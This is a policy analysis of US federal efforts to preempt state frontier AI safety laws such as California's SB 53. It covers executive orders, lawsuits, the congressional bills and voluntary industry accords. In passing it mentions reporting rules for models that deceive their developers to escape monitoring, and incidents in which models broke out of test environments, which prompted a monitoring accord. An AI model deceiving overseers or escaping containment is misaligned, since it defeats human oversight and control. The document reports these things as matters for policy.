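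A coercion claim over BEAD money would be weak, because the money would not come close to that share. Congress gave the program $42.45 billion, and according to S&P Global, about half remains after the cost of building networks. The order targets this remainder, which it calls "non-deployment funds". California's whole allocation was about $1.9 billion, spread over several years, while the state spends more than $300 billion a year.

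California would have a better argument that Congress did not authorize the condition. Congress sets the conditions on federal grants, and an agency can add new ones only if a statute lets it. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorized that condition. The 2021 law that created BEAD deals with internet access and does not mention state AI laws. The order's wording reflects this limit, since it makes states ineligible only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

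A separate clause, covering other federal grants, tells agencies to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that have no conflicting AI laws or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce those laws while the funding lasts. If California signed such an agreement, SB 53 could remain law but go unenforced for several years. This would not require a court ruling or a vote of the legislature, though the governor or attorney general would have to agree to it.

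### What the trade and communications regulators can do

Federal agencies can preempt state law, but only within the powers Congress has given them. The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices and does not expressly preempt state law. The FTC argues instead for implied preemption, in which a federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the FTC's reasoning. Consumers expect AI systems to aim for accurate answers, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers its model toward another objective, such as an ideological one. If a state law requires the company to do this, obeying that law is no excuse, and the law may have to yield. Ordinary errors caused by the technology's limits don't count as deception. The FTC (2026) used Colorado's law as its example when it voted 2-0 to release the statement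 for comment.

Several objections seem strong. Arnold & Porter points out that a company could obey a state law that requires transparency or forbids discrimination and honestly tell its users that it does so. The FTC might answer that state laws make hidden steering more likely and so obstruct the federal purpose even without a direct conflict. In a joint comment, the digital rights group EFF (2026) and its partners said the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. They also argued that the statement would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. The administration therefore faces the same kind of free speech objection that it raises against the states. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) filed its own comment, citing its earlier criticism that the White House's legislative framework protects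 AI companies rather than people.

This has little bearing on SB 53, which does not require developers to change their models' outputs. A company can publish a safety framework and report incidents without deceiving anyone. A policy statement also has little legal weight, because it only announces how an agency intends to use its powers. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading.

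The FCC standard would be a greater threat to SB 53 if it existed, because it would cover reporting and disclosure, as SB 53 does. But the FCC's authority to set such a standard is doubtful, because Congress created the agency to regulate communication by wire and radio, and training an AI model is neither. The FCC lost a similar case in 2019, when a federal appeals court struck down its attempt to bar all state net neutrality laws, which stop internet providers from favoring some traffic. The court reasoned that the FCC had itself disclaimed the power to regulate the subject. The same reasoning would probably defeat an FCC rule on frontier models, unless Congress passed a law giving the agency that role.

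### What happened to Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed SB 24-205 in May 2024. The act required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about jobs, housing, lending and health care. It could cover a simple program for sorting job applications, so it was not a frontier law. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before 1 February 2026, when it was due to take effect. They failed to agree on a rewrite, and in August 2025, more than three months before Trump's order, they postponed the date to 30 June 2026.

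xAI asked a federal court in April 2026 to block the act before the new date. The Justice Department filed to join the case on 24 April, the first time the federal government had directly joined a suit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). It did not rely on interstate commerce or preemption, the two grounds that the order spells out. The Justice Department alleged instead that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In its view the act made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcome by race or sex, while permitting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". Harmeet Dhillon, the assistant attorney general, said Colorado was making AI companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported.

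Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, agreed to halt enforcement of the state's AI act the same afternoon, and the judge approved both the halt and the federal intervention within hours, according to Cole, in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* observed that Weiser was already skeptical of the act. On 14 May the state repealed it and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026)).

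The replacement is narrower. It covers systems that process personal data and materially influence important decisions about people, and it requires developers to give their business customers technical documentation. The attorney general's office published draft rules in August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the lawsuit was still pending and enforcement remained suspended.

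The order's effect is hard to judge. The legislature replaced the act 20 days after the Justice Department's filing, so federal pressure may have decided the timing, but the governor had wanted changes since 2024 and the state had already delayed the act once. A lawsuit is most likely to succeed without a ruling when the officials defending the law don't much like it. In California, by contrast, Newsom chose to sign SB 53, and in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend further safety measures, which Mills expected to include outside evaluators and broader incident reporting. The equal protection argument also would not apply to SB 53, which sorts companies by computing power and revenue and does not mention race or sex.

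### Minnesota, and the frontier laws themselves

*DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the Justice Department had again taken xAI's side, this time in Minnesota. The state had banned technology that generates realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban began, arguing that it restricted speech. On 4 September, the judge declined to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after it passed to sue. The ruling did not address whether the ban violates the First Amendment, and xAI appealed the same day.

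By that reasoning, a developer that asked a court to suspend SB 53 now would have to explain why it had already complied for nearly a year. It could still sue and eventually win, but the act would probably stay in force in the meantime. Challengers to the New York and Illinois laws are in a slightly better position to seek a suspension, because those laws' duties have not yet begun.

Neither Colorado's act nor Minnesota's ban is a frontier safety law. Accounts of the federal campaign describe no suit by the government or a company against SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, though a low-profile case could have gone unreported. Companies have reasons not to sue. SB 53 mostly requires what the large developers had already promised to do, and a company that sued to keep its safety plans secret would look bad.

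The Justice Department may also be shifting its attention. In November 2026 it formed a task force, separate from the one that challenges state laws, to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### How the states responded

State attorneys general have mostly continued as before. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Such a framework could set minimum standards that states may exceed, so the group was not asking for preemption.

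On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts under laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. They accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. The states are using general consumer laws of the kind that House Republicans presented in their letter as sufficient protection. Even if all state AI statutes were overridden, attorneys general could still use these consumer laws unless Congress preempted them too.

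The White House has had more success against state AI bills than against enacted laws. It has called legislators in Republican-led states to get AI bills changed, Axios reported in April. In February it told Utah's legislators that it opposed a bill requiring safety plans from frontier developers, and the bill failed. Democratic states have been harder to persuade. New York and Illinois both enacted their frontier laws after the order, and Connecticut passed a broad AI law that includes provisions on frontier models in June 2026.

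## Why has Congress not preempted state frontier AI laws?

Congress could preempt the state frontier laws with one statute, and some members have been trying to do so since May 2025, but no preemption clause has passed both houses. The first two attempts would have taken power from the states without setting federal rules. Two bills in 2026 did include federal rules. The second won over some critics of the first but stalled in committee. The main proposals since the November elections would leave stronger state laws in place.

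### The moratorium and the defense bill

House Republicans first tried to preempt state AI laws in the 2025 budget reconciliation bill. Their clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

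Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, satisfied the reconciliation rules by turning the ban into a condition on new broadband money, but it still faced opposition. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exemptions, but she backed out a day later and moved to strike the clause. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

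That margin exaggerates how unpopular preemption was, because Cruz knew by then that he had lost, and he and most other supporters of the clause voted to strike it. Still, the clause needed only a simple majority, and its backers could not find one in a Senate with 53 Republicans. Republicans disagreed about how preemption would affect state protections for children and artists, and Democrats had no reason to help because they would have got nothing in return for giving up the state laws.

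Trump revived the idea of preemption in November 2025 by calling for "one Federal Standard", according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). House Republican leaders then considered adding preemption to the annual defense authorization bill, which would still have needed Democratic votes in the Senate. The leaders never published a text. Republicans outside Congress, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, also objected. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill was the wrong place for the clause. Congress enacted the bill that month without a preemption clause, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trump had meanwhile signed Executive Order 14365.

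### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who said that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to act. They and two more members from each party released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

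The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. In exchange, frontier developers would have roughly the same obligations to the federal government as they have to California, and large ones would also have to hire licensed outside auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would run the system with $100 million a year.

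The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) displaces state laws in a section titled "Federalization", a gentler word that the sponsors preferred to "preemption". A document from Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized" and listed California's AB 2013, on training data, as preempted. Roll Call pointed out that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalized and preempted laws.

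The main dispute was over how many other state laws the clause would have preempted. Charlie Bullock (2026) analyzed its wording in *Congress Should Do Something*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. The phrase "specifically regulating" had never appeared in a federal preemption law. It is narrower than "relating to", which would cover almost any state law that mentions AI, but broader than "expressly regulates", which covers only laws that name the forbidden subject. Bullock expected judges to ask what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of meat from pigs too weak to walk. It argued that it was regulating sales, which federal law allowed, and not slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from regulating. The Court rejected that argument because the sales ban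 in effect told slaughterhouses what to do.

The pork producers, by contrast, lost their 2023 case because Congress had passed no preemption clause they could rely on. Bullock argued that such a clause would put a state rule on chatbots at risk if companies could comply only by changing how they train a model. The clause would almost certainly have covered Colorado's new act and Texas's AI law, which bans developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have covered several states' child safety rules for chatbots.

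The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labor groups also objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, had already been running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the clause. Neither sponsor appeared to have the backing of party leaders.

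### The FRONTIER Act

After seven weeks of revisions, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with the same four colleagues. They cut the workforce, education and research titles and kept the rules for frontier models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) replaces the earlier ban on state regulation of AI development with a list of three areas in which states may not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers: disclosure of how they handle catastrophic risks, outside audits of that work, and incident reports. States keep their general laws, their rules for companies and people who use AI, their child protection laws and control over their own purchases of AI.

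The narrower clause changed some minds. Bullock had judged the June draft worse than no law because of its preemption clause, but called FRONTIER "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. Capitol Releases reported that the digital rights group Public Knowledge also backed it. Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, described it as a clear improvement.

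The preemption clause in FRONTIER, the July bill, is narrower than the one in the June draft, but it is permanent, while the earlier one was temporary. Congress has yet to see a proposal that is both narrow and temporary. That version would be the easiest to defend, because it would remove only the state duties that a federal duty replaces, and only for a time.

The word "new" in the clause is also ambiguous. It could mean obligations that states create after the Act passes, in which case SB 53 would survive and only later laws would be preempted. King appears to read it that way. It could also mean any obligation beyond what the federal Act requires. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) supports the second reading, because it describes the clause as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The bill also supports that reading by barring states from enforcing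 such obligations as well as adopting them. Judges give a sponsor's summary little weight, however, so a developer and a state attorney general could have spent years in court over the word.

The House referred the bill to two committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page showed no further action as of September. All pending bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The bill was introduced in late July of an election year, which left few working weeks to pass it. By the autumn, a run of summer incidents involving AI models had made safety a bigger issue and Democrats expected to win seats, so waiting suited them better than compromising on preemption.

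### Anthropic's draft and the December bills

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53 in 2025, but its draft would have preempted that law and the other state frontier laws, much as FRONTIER would have, while exempting child safety laws. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could have blocked a model only by persuading a federal judge, who would not have had to defer to the department's views. Outside evaluators would not have needed a license, and the department could never have set standards for them.

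Safety advocates attacked the draft. They mainly objected that it would create a weak federal regime that Commerce could not tighten while shutting out the states, leaving another act of Congress as the only way to get stronger rules. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. No sponsor ever introduced the draft, so it matters mainly for the reaction, which showed that by October a preemption clause close to the one safety groups had accepted in July had become a liability.

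Three proposals were under discussion by early December. Trahan had revised FRONTIER without Obernolte, though the two were still talking. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act came from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and followed it with a discussion draft.

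The MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER bills would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). MONITOR would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. FRONTIER is the mildest and would set no binding federal safety standards.

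| Proposal | What states could not do | What they kept | Duration | Federal rules in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Enforce laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Laws that make AI easier to deploy | 10 years (5 in the failed Senate compromise) | None |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | No published text | No published text | No published text | No published text |
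| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Keep or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | General laws; laws on what happens after deployment | 3 years | Frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | General laws; rules for users of AI; child protection; state purchasing | No end date | The same, plus emergency orders to halt a model |
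| Anthropic draft, October 2026 | Regulate frontier AI safety, or suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Child safety and some other laws | No end date reported | Unlicensed evaluators; Commerce must ask a court to block a model |
| Revised FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI, December 2026 | Nothing, where the state law is stronger | All stronger laws | Does not apply | A Commerce regulator that can block models |

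### What would have happened to SB 53

The moratorium would have barred California until 2035 from enforcing SB 53's two main duties, publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. No federal requirements would have replaced them. Under Cruz's later version, the state could probably have kept the act by turning down the new broadband money. Companies might have kept publishing frameworks voluntarily, but they could have stopped at any time.

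The Great American AI Act would have suspended SB 53 for three years while putting similar requirements into federal law. Parts of the draft's transparency section copy SB 53 almost word for word. Developers would have reported incidents to CAISI instead of the state, with the same deadline as in California's law. They would have had to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, even if nobody was hurt, whereas the state laws require actual harm. They would no longer have had to report a model that deceived its developer to escape monitoring.

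FRONTIER would have tightened both duties for the companies it covered. It would have set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and restored deception to the list. It would also have directed the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which California cannot do under SB 53. To show why this matters, Bullock cites xAI, which complies with the California act by publishing a brief, general framework. Fines could have reached $1 million for each day a violation continued.

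The same bill would have left gaps if courts read "new" as Trahan's office does. The preemption clause has no delayed start, so California would have had to stop enforcing on the day the president signed. Developers would not have owed the federal government a framework for another year, and the department would have had up to 180 days to open a channel for incident reports. FRONTIER also replaces SB 53's yearly revenue test for the framework duty with a requirement of at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. The duty would have newly covered labs with heavy spending and modest sales, but no longer covered companies with large sales and small AI budgets.

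State attorneys general could still have opted in to receive the reports and sue for penalties. But a federal suit over the same violations would have put theirs on hold, so a Justice Department that wanted to go easy on a company could in principle have sued first and settled. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably have survived intact, since the preemption clause covers disclosures by developers, not by their employees.

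The December bills would leave both reporting duties in force, so a developer would report to California and to the Commerce Department unless California accepted the federal report as equivalent, which SB 53 already allows.

### One standard or many

Supporters of a national standard usually argue first that a patchwork of state laws is harmful. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in the findings of his model statute that state rules on model design and training burden interstate commerce, fragment safety practices and hurt start-ups and open-source developers in particular. King adds that contradictory state laws could force a company to build separate products for different states or leave some states altogether. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) promises a uniform standard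 in place of the patchwork.

These costs look small for the existing frontier laws, because a company can satisfy all three at once and start-ups are mostly exempt from the heavier duties. The patchwork argument is stronger as a prediction about future laws. State legislators are working on stricter ones, such as New York's bill on minimum standards for frameworks, and a state that required approval before release could delay a model nationwide.

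One objection to state laws is that developers release the same model everywhere, so California's legislators in effect write rules for people in Ohio who cannot vote them out. The reply is that the risks cross state lines too. If a model built in Texas helped someone release a pathogen, Californians would be among the victims, and while Congress does nothing, their own legislature is the only one that will act for them. A federal minimum standard would reduce the democratic problem but not remove it, because a stricter state could still in effect set the rules for everyone.

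Bullock's better case for federal law rests on capacity. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write rules for them, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors will therefore compete to be the least demanding. The Commerce Department could license auditors, police conflicts of interest and revoke licenses. A state government has a fraction of its staff and experience for this work. The federal government also needs time to build such expertise before an emergency. In June, lacking a law for the purpose, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from everyone.

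This is a strong argument for passing a federal law, but it doesn't show that the law must displace the states'. Commerce could license auditors while SB 53 stayed in force, as the December bills propose. Preemption is included to win votes. Trahan accepted it, and in return Obernolte accepted federal duties that he had not previously sought. Jung, who works at the think tank TechFreedom, argues that no preemption bill can pass without a bargain of that kind. Obernolte and Trahan defended their bargain in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and described bipartisan policy as the only kind "built to last". Maltzman and Shipan's evidence on major statutes suggests otherwise, since Congress was quicker to amend laws made by diverse coalitions.

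People who want to keep the state laws worry most that Congress will preempt them too early. States have passed three frontier laws, which legislators meant as first steps, while Congress has passed none. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June draft a "generational mistake" that would turn minimum requirements into the maximum allowed. Bullock expects the bigger loss to be laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when the risks may be clearer. A 2026 federal statute could remain the only rule long after it became too weak, because 41 senators could block any update.

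A sunset clause would answer part of this objection, so its absence from the July bill matters. But Congress can renew a temporary ban, as it repeatedly did with the ban on internet access taxes. Supporters of FRONTIER also argue that its details can change without Congress, because the Commerce Department would set the minimum requirements for frameworks and review them yearly. The department could raise the computing-power threshold that decides which models the law covers, but could not lower it, so the law, like SB 53, would miss dangerous models trained with less computing power. King, who supports the bill, would let the department move the threshold in either direction.

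States can also enforce their own laws if a federal agency fails to enforce its rules. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has shown little interest in AI safety, as Bullock notes, and a president can appoint someone with even less. On balance, the evidence favors federal minimum standards that states can exceed, though narrow preemption would be a tolerable concession if a strong federal law could not pass without it. The evidence does not support a broad ban on state laws, especially one without federal rules.

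### What the midterms changed

Democrats won control of both houses in November 2026 and take over on 3 January 2027. On the morning after the vote, they were on course for 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 of the 435 House seats (Hashim 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*).

Both sides of the AI debate had raised money for the campaign. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants a light national standard, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded Public First to support candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to an affiliated group, Public First Action, in February 2026. These are early figures, and both networks kept raising and spending money until the election.

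The industry's election spending achieved little. Its super PAC, Leading the Future, lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it had entered, while the safety groups' candidates did well. This is weak evidence about the influence of AI money, since one loss in a landslide could have many causes and groups that backed Democrats would have done well anyway. Hashim, who favors stronger regulation, did not think AI had decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But members of Congress had feared that an industry super PAC would punish them for supporting regulation, and they now have less reason to fear that.

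The new Democratic majorities can easily block a preemption bill. Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor, and a Republican moratorium failed to win even a simple majority in a Republican Senate. Passing a law of their own is harder. With 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republicans to end a filibuster, and then Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republicans in the House. Attaching the law to a spending or defense bill could avoid a separate Senate vote, but that bill would also need Trump's signature.

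The threat to SB 53 has therefore changed since 2025. The next Congress is very unlikely to pass a moratorium on state laws without federal rules to replace them, but Trump has wanted a single national standard since at least November 2025 and could refuse to sign a strong federal law unless it preempts state laws. Even Hashim, writing the day after the election, expected the eventual bill to include some preemption, though narrower than FRONTIER's. Democrats who want binding rules on frontier developers may then have to choose between those rules and the state laws.

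## How lasting are federal safety commitments made by executive order or voluntary accord?

Congress has passed no frontier AI statute, so the federal government has managed the risks of these models through presidential orders and company promises. Both are easy to abandon, but parts of them have lasted, including some whose terms looked weak.

### What outlived Biden's order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It mostly directed federal agencies to protect people from AI's risks, reduce algorithmic discrimination and promote American innovation, according to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Its one binding requirement for frontier developers relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from industry for national defense. Companies training a model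 with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of their safety tests.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the reporting duty ended with it. Commerce had proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have required the reports every three months, but never finalized it. A final regulation would have taken longer to withdraw than the order did.

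Work that agencies had already completed was harder to undo. Three days after the revocation, Trump told agencies to review their work under Biden's order and drop whatever conflicted with his own policy, so what survived depended on whether the new administration had a use for it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did not withdraw its guidance on the risks of generative AI. The White House budget office rewrote the rules on agencies' own use of AI in April 2025 but kept the chief AI officers and the extra checks on high-impact systems. Rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could help someone make a pathogen, were less durable. In May 2025, Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one.

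The cancelled order's computing threshold of 10^26 operations also remains in state law. California used it in SB 53 to define which companies the law covers, and New York copied California's definitions.

The AI Safety Institute lasted too, under another name. The Commerce Department had set it up inside NIST in November 2023 to test advanced models. No act of Congress created it, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could rename it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 simply by announcing the change. Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The new mandate concentrated on cyber, biological and chemical threats, and added testing foreign models and resisting foreign regulation of American companies.

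The institute's testing expanded after the change. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in August 2024 to let it examine their models before release, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces CAISI's present agreements to that Biden-era process. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI early access as well. The compulsory reports ended the day Trump revoked Biden's order, while the voluntary testing gained members under a president who had promised to deregulate. Companies had reason to keep taking part because they got expert testing and some goodwill from officials.

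CAISI's position in the government is still insecure. Trump's order of June 2026 gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the main decision about which models need scrutiny. The order does not mention CAISI and gives Commerce only a consulting role, through NIST.

### The June 2026 order and the models held back

Trump postponed a signing ceremony that the White House had planned for 21 May over worries that the policy could weaken America's technological edge, as PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported. The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

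Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA develops a classified test of a model's hacking abilities, and its director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places this access period before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days. Many summaries, including King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, instead describe it as the period before public release.

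The order states that it authorizes no mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed either without a new statute or existing authority, and the order cites no such authority.

Officials finalized the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that a coalition from the left and the right wants it released, and that the White House left most open-source developers out of the preview. Secrecy makes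 the framework less durable because officials could weaken or drop it without anyone outside noticing.

Events soon tested how voluntary the arrangement was. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, DW reported. The company disabled both models for every customer the same day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), presumably because it could not quickly identify foreign nationals. Two weeks later the government let it restore Mythos 5 to selected government organizations. Commerce ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had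 committed to work with officials on standards for assessing the security of its models.

The government needed only a request to get OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June the company confirmed that it would first offer the model only to organizations the government had vetted. OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process should "become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), but called its decision the best way to work with the administration toward wider access.

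The government's leverage comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, not from the June order. The law lets Commerce require a license before a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national, even inside the United States. It also exempts such decisions from the usual public comment and most court review. But because it covers exports, it gives the government no general power to keep a model from Americans. A developer that could verify its users' nationality might keep serving Americans during a ban, which would remove much of the government's leverage. Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider nationality checks.

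The left-leaning Center for American Progress considers the framework voluntary "in name only". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise argued on 26 June that the order had really set up an involuntary preapproval system. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the administration's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy".

The White House denies that it approves releases, and an official told CNBC that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Two anonymous sources told CNBC that the government was choosing who gets access, and one expected future rollouts to need its explicit approval. The evidence that the government intervened in June is solid, since Commerce issued the directive and OpenAI confirmed the request, but there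 is much less evidence of a standing approval rule. The system is better described as voluntary, though the government has shown that it can punish a company whose release it dislikes.

Such a system could weaken or strengthen in 2029 even if the order stays the same. The 2018 law does not expire with the administration, so a new president could use the export power more often, or end the pressure by no longer using it.

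### The Accord and the promises of 2023

Nvidia and five AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September after a series of incidents in which models broke out of their test environments. "Super Intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to assess the controls, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this.

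Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in early October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its powers were unclear at first (IBTimes UK, *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to Win AI Race*, 2026). On 3 December its leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The last column of the table is a judgement.

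| Deadline | What each company committed to do | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whatever the company discloses |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company can name one |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whatever the company discloses |
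| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | Very little, because the company only has to try |

Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadlines help because, from 1 January, journalists can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire one in December and still have no completed audit a year later.

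All but one of the six companies that signed the 2026 Accord, xAI, had made similar promises before. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the Biden White House eight voluntary commitments, including promises to have outside experts test new models before release, protect the weights, and publish reports on what the models could do. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, according to an announcement reproduced by the Longterm Wiki. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the 2026 Accord.

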